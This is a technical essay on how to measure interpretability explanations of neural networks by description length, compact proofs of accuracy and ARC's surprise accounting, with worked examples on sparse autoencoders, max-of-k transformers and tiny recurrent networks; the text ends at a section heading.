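Another analyst might design a better code, such as one that saves bits when several rules share a condition. The ideal limit for such codes is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. No practical code can describe an object in fewer bits than this, except by a fixed number that depends on the programming language.

No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. This second program might be only a few thousand bits long, yet it would print a string that, by definition, no program shorter than a million bits can print. Trying every short program doesn't help either, because some run forever and there is no general way to tell which.

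Any working code gives an upper limit on an explanation's Kolmogorov complexity. If an analyst can send a rule list in 300 bits, the list's Kolmogorov complexity is at most 300 bits plus the length of a program that decodes the message. The analyst usually can't show that no shorter description exists. In practice, researchers fix a code and compare the lengths of explanations under it.

### Bits per token for a sparse autoencoder

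Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a way to send a model's activations to a friend. The sender transmits the decoder once and then, for each token, the active latents. Each active latent needs a name and a value, which gives an upper limit on the cost:

bits per token ≤ L0 × (B + log2 D)

D is now the number of latents in the dictionary, and B is the number of bits used for each value. A public SAE for GPT-2 has an L0 of 65 and 25,000 latents. With 7-bit values, each active latent takes B + log₂ D = 7 + 14.6 bits, for a total of 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw activations at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits.

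Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider the sparsest possible dictionary, with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. L0 is then 1 and D is 50,257¹²⁸, so naming the active latent takes 1,999 bits. The paper reports a description length of 13,993 bits per token, which is 7 × 1,999. But the formula adds the 7 bits for the value to the bits for the name, which gives 2,006. With this correction, the dictionary needs fewer bits than raw activations rather than more, though still more than the SAE.

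The formula also leaves out the decoder. Ayonrinde and colleagues justify this by noting that the sender transmits it only once, so it adds fewer bits per token as the data grow. That is reasonable for the GPT-2 SAE, whose decoder takes about 134 million bits at 7 bits per number, or 0.13 bits per token over a billion tokens. The argument fails for a dictionary that memorises the data by giving each of a billion tokens its own latent. Naming a latent takes only 30 bits, so under the formula this dictionary would easily beat the SAE, but its decoder adds another 5,376 bits per token. The decoder's length is therefore what rules out memorisation, and a comparison that includes very wide SAEs should count it.

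At ordinary widths, the formula penalises extra latents only lightly. With 7-bit values, an SAE with 32,768 latents and 32 active per token uses 704 bits per token. Quadrupling the dictionary adds two bits to each latent's name, which raises the total to 768, while quadrupling the number of active latents raises it to 2,816. Yet in the scaling law for GPT-4, quadrupling the dictionary reduced the error about two-thirds as much as quadrupling the number of active latents. Someone who has to interpret every latent might well find the larger dictionary the greater burden.

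The comparison with raw activations has one more weakness, which the paper acknowledges. The SAE reproduces only 93% of the variance, and sending the rest would take more bits. To avoid this problem when choosing between SAEs, Ayonrinde and colleagues compare only those with similar reconstruction errors:

1. Set the largest acceptable error.
2. Train SAEs of different widths and L0 values that meet it.
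3. Round the latents' values more and more coarsely until the error exceeds the limit.
4. Calculate the entropy of each latent's rounded values and add up the results.
5. Choose the SAE with the smallest total.

They tried this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with a maximum squared error of 0.015 and about 5 bits per value. Wide SAEs with a low L0 had latents that looked like whole digits from the dataset, while narrow SAEs with a high L0 had latents for small fragments. The shortest description came from an SAE between these extremes, whose latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

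A person would probably choose the strokes too, since they are reusable parts of digits. Comparing L0 at equal error would have favored the SAE with whole digits. But this is one small dataset, and the researchers judged the latents by eye.

### Feature splitting and independent additivity

As a dictionary grows, an SAE often replaces a general latent with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Splitting can be useful when the narrower latents capture a real distinction. But some SAEs learn dozens of latents for the letter P in different contexts, and together these explain little more than a single latent would.

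Ayonrinde and colleagues analyse a case with two yes–no features, A and B. An SAE can have one latent for each feature and activate both when the features occur together, or it can have three latents, for "A only", "B only" and "both", with the same reconstruction. The figures in the table are for features that each occur on 10% of inputs, with a separate code for each latent. The description length of a latent that is active with probability p is then the entropy of a yes–no event with that probability.

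| How often A and B occur together | Latents | L0 | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | Two | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 1% of inputs (independent) | Three | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| 9% of inputs | Two | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 9% of inputs | Three | 0.11 | 0.598 |

Splitting lowers L0 in both cases, but it makes the description longer when the features are independent. The descriptions with and without splitting are equally long when A and B occur together on about 2.5% of inputs, two and a half times the chance rate. Above that, the description with a latent for the combination is shorter. This seems sensible, because two features that nearly always occur together behave much like one.

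The result depends on giving each latent its own code. A code for all the latents together could use the fact that "A only" and "both" never occur at once, or that B is usually present when A is. It would need 0.938 bits in the independent case and 0.595 bits in the correlated case, whichever dictionary the SAE used, so it would not favor either one.

Ayonrinde and colleagues justify the separate codes with a property they call independent additivity. An explanation has it if explaining several latents together amounts to explaining each one and adding up the results:

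e(z₁ + z₂ + ...) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + ...

Here zᵢ is the contribution of latent i, and e is the explanation of it. In ordinary language, someone who understands "big", "blue" and "ball" separately also understands "big blue ball". Without this property, a reader would have to learn how latents interact, and a dictionary of 25,000 latents has about 312 million pairs. An SAE's decoder has this property because it adds up directions. A decoder that combined latents nonlinearly might compress the activations further, but readers could not understand its latents one at a time.

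The property also allows latents arranged in trees, where a child can be active only if its parent is. The sender then transmits the child only when the parent is active. This matters for absorption, as the earlier example of mammals and pigs shows. In the original version, 80% of inputs mention a mammal and 40% mention a pig. The last column covers rarer topics, which 2% and 1% of inputs mention.

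| Dictionary | Bits per input, common topics | Bits per input, rare topics |
|---|---|---|
| "Mammal" and "pig", coded separately | 1.69 | 0.222 |
| "Mammal except pigs" and "pig, including its mammal part" | 1.94 | 0.162 |
| "Mammal", with "pig" as its child | 1.52 | 0.161 |

For common topics, the correct dictionary has a shorter description than the absorbed one, although the absorbed one has a lower L0. For rare topics, which are probably more typical of language models, an ordinary SAE with absorption has the shorter description. The tree has the shortest description in both cases, but only barely for rare topics. These figures assume that latents are either on or off. Latents in language models vary in strength, and a merged latent can't represent two strengths that vary independently.

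Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that description length solves three problems of SAEs: unwanted feature splitting, the choice of width, and the lack of a unique explanation. This seems overstated. Description length discourages splitting for features that rarely occur together, but it still favours absorption for rare topics, and it adds only a small penalty for width unless the decoder's bits are counted.

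### Fidelity as a threshold

Ayonrinde and colleagues set a maximum error and then look for the shortest description, which is a constraint instead of a sum. Gauderis and colleagues give a general argument for this approach. They start from the two-part message and treat its first part as the explanation's complexity and its second as its lack of faithfulness. A scientist with noisy data needs the sum to decide how much of the data is worth modelling. But an interpreter has the network itself and can measure an explanation's error without noise, so Gauderis and colleagues minimise complexity subject to a threshold that the user chooses. (Surprise accounting, by contrast, keeps the sum.)

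Their measure of complexity, compositional description length, adds up the bits needed to describe the wiring between a model's components, to describe the components themselves, and to relate the components to concepts that a person understands. The researchers prove that this total is an upper limit on the length of the shortest explanation.

They illustrate the first two parts with a small linear model that reads 64 numbers and identifies an animal and its colour. Each parameter takes 8 bits to describe, and each component or connection takes 16. As one large matrix, the model takes 2,096 bits. A version with separate outputs for animal and colour that share a hidden layer takes 1,824. Removing an unneeded connection from the hidden layer to the colour output reduces the total to 1,744 and makes the two tasks independent.

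The model is linear, so the two matrices leading to the animal output can be multiplied into one. This shortens the description further, to 128 parameters and seven components and connections, or 1,136 bits. Even in a toy example, a reasonable sequence of improvements can leave the description well above its minimum length.

These figures don't include the bits needed to relate components to human concepts, and the researchers don't say how to measure them. They do prove that restructuring a model shortens the full explanation only if it saves at least as many bits in wiring and components as it adds in interpretation, a condition they call the parsimony criterion.

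### Describing a network's parameters

SAEs describe activations, which are the results of a computation. Parameter decomposition instead describes the parameters that carry it out. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, divide a network into components that add up to its original parameters. A component can cover several layers, and ideally each input needs only a few. They derive the method's training objectives from a description length for each input:

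bits = sum over active components of (log2 C + α × rank)

C is the number of components, so identifying one of them takes log2 C bits. The rank measures how much a component does. A rank-one matrix responds to a single direction in its input, and its output always lies along a single direction. α is the number of bits counted for each unit of rank.

This formula determines when two components should count as one. Suppose there are 1,024 components, so naming one takes 10 bits, and α is 5. Two rank-one components take 30 bits when both are active. Merged, they need only one name and take 20 bits, but the sender must send both whenever either is active. If the two are active equally often, merging saves bits only when each is active more than half the time the other is. At α = 0, everything merges and the explanation is the original network. A very large α keeps every component at rank one.

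Braun and colleagues' method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models, with small errors. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, call that method impractical because it needs a lot of computation and is sensitive to its settings. Their replacement uses only rank-one pieces. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that the replacement learns which pieces matter on each input instead of always selecting a fixed number.

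Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They found 9,972 pieces in use, of which about 205 mattered for each token. Naming those 205 takes about 2,700 bits. With only the important pieces, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the computation by decomposing only the mechanisms that a chosen set of inputs uses.

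A short description of this kind could easily be false. For each input, someone could invent a component with a few parameters that gives the right output, then add one last component so that they all sum to the original network. Each input would need only one component, but the result would be a lookup table unrelated to how the network works. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require that the components unimportant for an input can be removed in any combination, fully or partly, without changing the output for that input. The lookup table fails this test because keeping only some of the components for other inputs would ruin the output.

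Their training looks for the most damaging combinations, and the requirement seems to prevent feature splitting. The method always used about 6,500 to 7,000 pieces when they gave it between half and four times the original number. Transcoders used nearly all their available latents, whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000.

But the decomposition meets this requirement only partly. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination and 40.2 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would be too strict a requirement, since such a search can add up tiny, unrelated effects that would almost never coincide in practice. But they also think a decomposition could be much more robust than theirs.

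### Short codes and readable ones

The obvious objection to description length is that a shorter explanation can be harder to understand. For example, compressing a rule list into a zip file may make it shorter, but nobody can read the result. Independent additivity partly answers this objection by excluding codes whose parts make sense only together, but it doesn't ensure that a person can understand each part.

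Bushnaq and colleagues raise a related problem with their own method. They want a short description of the network's computation, including what happens when pieces interact through its nonlinear units. Their method instead minimises the length of a description of the parameters in use, which they call "merely a proxy measure". They know of no general measure of how simple a piece's computation is.

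The shortest description also depends on what the reader already has. When Bushnaq and colleagues group pieces into larger components, they consider two readers. One already has the full dictionary and needs only the names of the active components, at about 13 bits each if every piece is its own component. The other sees a single input in isolation and needs the components themselves, which contain thousands of numbers. Shortening the first reader's description favours merging pieces that often work together, while shortening the second's favours keeping them apart. The researchers combine the two description lengths using a weight, α, that they did not tune carefully. Prior knowledge similarly affects description length, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it relative to a background theory.

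Some evidence suggests that these short descriptions are readable. Bushnaq and colleagues showed a language model several inputs on which a piece mattered and one on which it didn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. After they excluded cases where a piece mattered only slightly, their pieces scored about as well as ordinary transcoder latents and better than transcoders trained to reproduce the model's final output. The pieces therefore seem no harder to recognise than latents, but the test doesn't show whether anyone can follow how 205 of them work together.

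Gauderis and colleagues also accept that a concise description may be hard to understand. They address this with a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures that people find easier to interpret. They prove that, with such a code, any restructuring that shortens the model's description also satisfies the parsimony criterion. But most of the difficulty remains, because finding the code requires knowing what people find easy to interpret.

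The response times that Lage and colleagues measured could be a starting point. A code based on them would use as many bits for a definition as for five or six rules, and sometimes more bits for a name than for the longer phrase it replaces.

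## Trading proof length against guaranteed accuracy

A short description of a model may be inaccurate, so its error needs a separate measurement. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose using the explanation to prove that the model gets at least a certain share of its answers right. If the explanation is good, the proof should be short and the guaranteed share close to the true one. Complexity is then the computation needed to check the proof, and fidelity is

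proved accuracy / true accuracy

Unlike a circuit's normalised score, this ratio can't exceed 1, because a valid proof never guarantees a higher accuracy than the model has. But the ratio concerns only accuracy, so a value close to 1 doesn't mean that anyone understands the model's mistakes.

Each proof combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program reads the model's weights and calculates a lower bound on accuracy, and the argument shows that the bound is valid for any weights. Gross and colleagues approximate the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. They don't count the time people spend studying the model or looking for the proof.

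An analyst can prove a bound on a model's accuracy without understanding the model. Every model is right at least 0% of the time, and running the model on every input gives its exact accuracy. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross tells the podcaster Filan that running it on only some inputs gives a straight line between these extremes of proof length and guaranteed accuracy. An explanation is useful to the extent that it allows a better trade-off than this line.

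### Three proofs about one small model

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, the type of network used for language models, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each model has a single attention head and no MLP layers. On average, the models get 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences right. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one and copies what it attends to, so the model usually outputs the largest number.

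The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies: a brute-force proof, a "cubic" proof, and 100 variants of a "sub-cubic" proof. "Cubic" and "sub-cubic" describe how the required computation grows with the size of the vocabulary, here the 64 possible numbers.

The brute-force proof uses no knowledge of the model and runs it on every sequence. Gross and colleagues estimate that this takes 2⁴⁷ operations. That looks too high, since there are 2²⁴ sequences and running such a small model on each one takes roughly 2¹⁶ operations, for a total of about 2⁴⁰. The other proofs are far shorter by either estimate.

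The cubic proof relies on the model getting the right answer by attending to one number, with everything else having only a small effect. The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from the four positions. Gross and colleagues prove that a model like this gets a sequence of four different numbers right if it gets certain simpler sequences right. For 50, 12, 31, 7, the simpler sequences keep the largest number (50) and the last (7), and include at most one of the others, as in 50, 12, 12, 7 or 50, 31, 31, 7. The program therefore needs to check only combinations of three numbers, assuming the least favourable order for each. This takes about 2²⁵ operations and proves an accuracy of at least 95.3%. With the same number of operations, an analyst who didn't understand the model could test about 500 sequences, which would prove an accuracy of at least 0.003%.

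The sub-cubic proof also uses the fact that attention rises with a number's size and hardly depends on which number comes last. The program can therefore group all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for the group. If a sequence contains a smaller number too close to the largest, the program counts that sequence as an error. The proof takes about 2²¹ operations and guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.702.

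About half of that guarantee depends on how the program handles effects that cancel. Suppose one part of the model adds 10 to the right answer's score when the largest number is even and subtracts 10 when it is odd, while another part does the opposite. Their effects always cancel, but adding their separate worst cases gives −20. To avoid this, the program takes one part's average effect for each value of the largest number and moves it into the other part before computing the worst cases. Without this step, the guarantee falls to 0.349.

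The table gives seven of the strategies, with accuracies averaged over the 151 models and operation counts rounded to the nearest power of two. "Low-rank" means the program uses a simplified version of a matrix and a bound on the resulting error. The "direct path" is the part of the last number's effect on the output that bypasses the attention head. One row is certainly dominated by another, even allowing for the rounding.

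| Proof | Proved accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.999 | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 0.953 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, low-rank attention | 0.675 | 2²² | 2¹² |
| Sub-cubic, low-rank direct path | 0.633 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, low-rank attention and direct path | 0.610 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, cheapest error limit for attention | 0.316 | 2²¹ | 2¹² |

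The dominated row is the one with low-rank attention only. It guarantees less accuracy than the plain sub-cubic proof and takes more operations, since its count rounds to 2²² and the plain proof's rounds to 2²¹. The rows that share 2²¹ can't be ranked by number of operations. The low-rank direct path, for example, might take slightly fewer operations than the plain version, and then neither would dominate the other.

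The cubic proof's advantage over brute force grows with the length of the input. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, Gross and colleagues estimate that brute force would take 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which no computer could perform. The cubic proof guarantees 88.4% accuracy and takes under two minutes.

### Unexplained dimensionality

The table's last column gives the unexplained dimensionality, the researchers' measure of how much a proof leaves unexplained. It counts the free parameters someone would still have to fill in by observation to describe the model's behaviour, if the proof's assumptions about the model's structure are right. Brute force treats the model as an unknown function that gives 64 scores for each of 2²⁴ sequences, so it leaves 2³⁰ free parameters. The cubic proof splits the model into three tables of 64 × 64 numbers and two of 64 × 4, which leaves 12,800 free parameters,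 or about 2¹⁴.

Proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tend to be shorter, partly because both quantities reflect how much the program has to check case by case. One exception is the proof with low-rank attention, which has fewer unexplained dimensions than the plain sub-cubic proof but takes longer to check.

Holding the proof's length fixed gives a better test of whether understanding helps. Some of the sub-cubic proofs assume that the table of attention scores is nearly rank one, meaning that every row is close to a multiple of the same row. Among the 151 models, the same proof gave tighter guarantees for those that fit this assumption better. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, the fit accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness. Across all the strategies, though, proofs that use more understanding guarantee less, because they are also shorter.

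### Why small errors compound

A proof that ablates the unexplained part of a model must use the most damaging replacement values, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. As a result, a part that normally does almost nothing can make the guarantee useless.

The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix, and what remained looked like random noise. In the model they studied most closely, the product of these remainders changed the difference between two scores in the same row by less than 1.85. That is harmless, because the score rises by about 7 from one number to the next. But multiplying out the matrices is exactly the work that a shorter proof has to avoid, and cheaper checks give much looser limits:

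| How the limit is calculated | Limit on the difference |
|---|---|
| Multiply everything out and compare the entries | 1.85 |
| Best method found that avoids multiplying all four matrices | 5.67 |
| Largest factor by which the product can stretch a vector | 10.7 |
| The same factor for each matrix, multiplied together | 43 |
| Largest differences within rows, carried through one matrix at a time | 97 |
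| Overall size of each matrix, multiplied together | 2,732 |

With a limit of 97, the proof can't rule out that noise makes the model select a number that is 13 less than the largest. The last row of the earlier table uses this limit, and the guarantee there drops to 0.316. A limit of 2,732 is useless, because even the gap between 0 and 63 contributes only about 440.

The methods that use little compute must assume that the errors in the four matrices line up in the worst possible way. The errors don't actually do this, but Gross and colleagues know no short argument for why, and they suspect that often none exists. They suggest settling for what typically happens, as the heuristic estimate for the same model does (see the next section). Gross also told Filan about projects that retrain networks to suppress the noise, which would make proofs easier, but the proofs would then be about a different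 network.

### Testing rival explanations

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2025) used proofs to compare explanations of the same networks. The networks receive two rearrangements of five objects and output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier teams had explained such networks in different ways. Wu and colleagues found a structure that both had missed, in which each rearrangement shuffles a small set of vectors inside the network. If their explanation is right, the score the network gives a candidate answer depends only on how that answer differs from the correct one.

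Their program turns this explanation into a guarantee in four steps:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It finds the margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer. One run is enough, because the margin is the same for every input.
3. For each input, it calculates a limit on how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the inputs for which the margin exceeds this limit.

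A false explanation can't inflate the result, because the program checks the idealised network against the real one.

Wu and colleagues tested 100 networks. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for brute force. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, but the average guarantee was only 50.4%. The researchers found that many of the networks where it failed did not fit the explanation, for instance because they lacked some of the required neurons. The average guarantee was 91.7% among the 55% that did fit, which implies that the guarantees for the rest were close to zero. The failed proofs therefore exposed gaps in the researchers' understanding.

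One of the earlier explanations, based on groups of rearrangements that a neuron treats alike, gave a guaranteed accuracy of 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues don't regard this as strong evidence against the explanation, because they had to turn an informal explanation into a program and may have allowed for worse cases than necessary. A tight guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, and a more demanding test than the earlier team's experiments, which altered the network's internal values. When Wu and colleagues repeated those experiments on a network that the explanation cannot fit, the results still favoured the explanation.

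### Proofs from crosscoders

Researchers wrote all these proofs by hand, for one task at a time. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a method that could in principle work for any model with a crosscoder, an SAE that covers several layers at once. The proof follows the crosscoder's reconstruction through the model and limits the error at each layer:

error after layer l ≤ K × (error after layer l − 1) + new error at layer l

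K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If every layer can double a difference and adds a new error of 0.1, an initial error of 0.1 can grow to 3.1 after four layers.

To keep the proof short, the program has to work out each latent's effect separately and add up the results, which fails when latents interact. Suppose one latent contributes 3 to a neuron's input and another contributes −2. A ReLU neuron outputs 1 when it receives both, but the separate outputs are 3 and 0, which add up to 3. The paper's solution is to keep only the dominant latent at each neuron, the one with the largest contribution, and count the others as error. The interaction between the dominant latent and another latent j at neuron k is

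interaction = |aⱼ| × ‖wₖ‖ / N

where aⱼ is latent j's contribution to the neuron's input, wₖ is the vector of the neuron's output weights, and N is a constant that makes layers comparable.

The crosscoder can also be trained with a penalty on a related quantity, the average size of all the non-dominant contributions, which gives another tradeoff curve. On a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the dominant latent's average share of the contributions to a neuron was 30% without the penalty. Training with the penalty could raise this share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction loss, and to 92% with a 25% increase. The researchers then deleted everything except the dominant latent at each neuron in the model's second layer, for every token. This kept 63% of the loss recovered by the full reconstruction when the penalty weight was 200, compared with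 10% without the penalty.

The reconstruction loss understates the harm done by the penalty. At a penalty weight of 1,000, the reconstruction loss rose by only about 20%, but the loss recovered by the full reconstruction in the second layer fell to half its unpenalised value. Even with no latents ablated, loss recovered fell from over 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last. The latents were still about as easy to describe in words as before.

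The penalty can't remove interactions that a model depends on. In a small network trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), each neuron combines at least two components that carry different information. The researchers could not raise the dominant share much above 60% in this network before reconstruction broke down. A curve that stays flat for longer, as in the story-writing model, suggests that the model depends less on such combinations.

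The guarantees for whole models remained vacuous, meaning they ruled out nothing. The paper gives non-vacuous guarantees for a single MLP layer, but it does not fully treat attention or the steps that normalise activations. Before the paper appeared, Gross told Filan that guarantees for whole models would almost certainly be vacuous unless the crosscoder had nearly as many latents as the dataset had inputs. A crosscoder that large could memorise the data, and checking the proof would take about as long as running the model on every input.

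## Surprise accounting: charging for the explanation and for what it leaves unexplained

A proof must assume the worst about whatever it leaves unexplained. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that supported Gross and colleagues' work, therefore considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. Its researcher Jacob Hilton described an alternative in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (June 2024). The idea is to assume that the parts of a network have no hidden relationship until someone points one out, then count in bits how much the known relationships explain.

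### Heuristic explanations

A heuristic explanation is an argument that gives a best guess based on the structure people have found so far, and assumes there is no other structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but nobody knows of a pattern in the digits either, so it is reasonable to treat them as random and guess one in ten. If someone found a pattern, the guess would change, whereas no such discovery can overturn a valid proof. ARC accepts this weaker standard and hopes that a thorough enough search for structure will make the conclusions reliable.

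People who study circuits already reason this way. If a neuron that detects curves feeds into a later neuron in the right pattern, they conclude that the later neuron detects curves too, without first proving that no other neuron cancels the signal.

Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, applied the idea to a network like the ones in Gross and colleagues' paper. It reads ten different numbers between 1 and 64 and should output the largest. Wu estimated the average probability that the network gives to the right answer:

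1. Suppose the largest number is v. Use the weights to work out the distribution of the attention score for v's position, and the distribution for the other positions.
2. Treat these scores as independent, and combine them to estimate the share of attention that v receives.
3. Estimate the distribution of the network's score for each possible answer, again treating the parts as independent.
4. Convert the scores into a probability for the right answer, and average over all values of v.

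The program stores each distribution as ten numbers, the averages of its ten equal slices. It took about three seconds and estimated 0.99992, while the true value was 0.99990. Checking every possible input would take about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ runs of the network.

The estimate is slightly too high, which could never happen with a valid lower bound. Wu also tested 100 copies of the network with random noise added to the weights, and the estimates for those were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. The method offers no guarantee, but its estimates are much closer to the true value than the bounds from the proofs.

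### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

An accurate estimate is not necessarily a good explanation, since it may rely on a great many facts that just happen to be true. Surprise accounting charges for those facts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the facts about the model that the explanation relies on. A fact that had an even chance of being true adds one bit. The second term measures how unlikely the model's behaviour still is once we know the explanation. These terms correspond to the length of a proof and the looseness of its guarantee, but both are measured in bits.

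Hilton's example is a circuit with eight true–false inputs, all of which feed into both a top half and a bottom half. Each half has seven AND and OR gates, which combine the inputs in pairs over three layers, and a final gate joins the two halves. Some wires also have a NOT gate, which flips the signal. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total bits |
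|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each output is like a coin toss, and 256 tosses that all come up TRUE carry 256 bits.

The final gate could have been an AND or an OR, so specifying that it is an OR takes one bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three-quarters of random inputs. Each TRUE output therefore carries log2(1/0.75), or about 0.415, bits of surprise, and 256 of them carry 106.25 bits.

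The next explanation compares each wire in the top half with the matching wire in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one wire of each pair has a NOT gate. In later layers, either both have one or neither does. There are 15 pairs, so checking them takes 15 bits. The matching signals in the two halves therefore start out as exact opposites. If they enter gates of opposite types, one AND and one OR, the outputs are exact opposites too. If the gates are the same type, the correlation disappears on average. The explanation doesn't yet include the gate types, so the correlation halves at each layer, from −1 to −0.5, −0.25 and finally −0.125. This raises the chance of TRUE only from 75% to 78.125%, and the remaining surprise falls to 91.17 bits.

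The last explanation adds that every AND in the top half matches an OR in the bottom half, and every OR matches an AND. Specifying this for the seven pairs takes seven bits. "Not (a and b)" means the same as "(not a) or (not b)", so the bottom half is the negation of the top half. One of the two must therefore be TRUE, and no surprise remains.

Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits and saves 15.08, a net saving of only 0.08 bits, but the last step depends on this pattern. If the explanation included the AND and OR gates but not the NOT gates, the signals in the two halves would still look unrelated. The total would then be 8 + 106.25 = 114.25 bits, which is more than if the explanation included only the final gate. Together, the two patterns take 22 bits to describe and save 106.25.

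An automated search that improves an explanation in small steps could stop at about 107 bits, because neither pattern helps much without the other. This could be a problem for ARC, which hopes to find explanations by adjusting their free parameters with gradient descent to reduce total surprise.

### When to stop looking

The table doesn't show whether an explanation with fewer than 23 bits exists. To judge whether one might, Hilton compares the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour, also measured in bits. For example, picking the best of 1,024 random circuits is 10 bits of optimisation, and can produce a one-in-1,024 coincidence. If an explanation's total surprise is much larger than the optimisation, the explanation has probably missed something. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

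Hilton chose the top half at random and then built the bottom half as its negation. This fixed seven gates and 14 possible NOT gates in the bottom half. It also fixed the final gate and the match between that gate's two inputs. These are 23 yes–no choices, the same number of bits as in the best explanation.

The best explanation in this example is also a proof, but in other cases it may not be. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, whose outputs are designed to look random, the best available explanation might treat them as random.

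The same comparison helps to decide when a lookup table is good enough. Suppose a network has memorised the answers to 1,000 unrelated yes–no questions. A table of the answers takes 1,000 bits and leaves nothing unexplained. With no explanation, all 1,000 bits are unexplained, so the table only moves the surprise into the explanation without reducing the total. Now suppose that a 30-bit rule correctly gives 600 of the answers, all on one recognisable topic. The rule and a table for the other 400 total 430 bits, so the full table is no longer good enough. If no such rule exists, the network has merely memorised the answers, and the table is as good an explanation as any.

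Wu's estimate for the largest-number network is accurate but may fail this test. Its total surprise should be at most roughly the network's parameter count of 8,512, and less if slightly different weights would work just as well. Wu has not done the full calculation but strongly suspects that the estimate exceeds this limit. This seems plausible because the program works out thousands of intermediate distributions from the weights, and each may contain surprising facts.

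### Fully understanding ten parameters

In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* released a collection of tiny networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as test cases for surprise accounting and related measures. The family that ARC has studied longest reads a list of numbers and gives the position of the second-largest. The networks are recurrent, which means they read one number at a time and update a hidden state h:

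new h = ReLU(W_hh h + W_hi x)

After the last number, W_oh h gives one score per position, and the highest score is the network's answer.

The smallest network in the case study has two hidden neurons and ten parameters. It reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second-largest is the smaller one. It makes about one error in 13,000 pairs.

To explain this, ARC looked at the score for the second position minus the score for the first. This difference should be positive when x₀ is larger than x₁ and negative when it is smaller. The network has no constant terms, so the plane of possible inputs divides into six wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge,

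difference = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive. If they were equal everywhere, the network would always be right. In four of the wedges they don't have to be equal, as long as the correct one is larger. In the other two they must be almost equal, because the line where the right answer changes runs through them. The explanation relies on these facts:

| Fact checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten parameters, and whether each of the four in W_hh is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
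| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four wedges | 4 |
| That the coefficients in the other two wedges are equal to about one part in 2¹¹ | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Steps that work for any weights add no surprise. For example, ARC rescaled the neurons to simplify the network without changing its outputs. A fact that follows from earlier ones also shouldn't be counted again.

From the near-equality, ARC calculated an error rate of one in 2π × 2¹¹, or about one in 13,000. This is very close to the measured rate, so almost no surprise remains, and the total is about 40 bits. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no more than the bits of optimisation used to select the network. It says 40 bits plausibly matches that optimisation, because training probably had to make the coefficients in the last two wedges almost equal.

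The weak point is ARC's estimate of the amount of optimisation, which it inferred from the same facts that the explanation uses. Storing the weights at 32 bits per parameter gives an upper limit of 320 bits, which is too loose to help much. A better check would be to draw weights at random many times and see how often the network does this well. If the true figure is 40 bits, about one draw in a trillion should succeed, though the answer would depend on how the weights were drawn.

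A more practical sign of understanding is that ARC could write down better weights by hand. With these weights, the two hidden neurons compute x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁, with negative values replaced by zero. Whichever is positive determines the answer, and the network gets every pair right.

### The networks with 32 and 432 parameters

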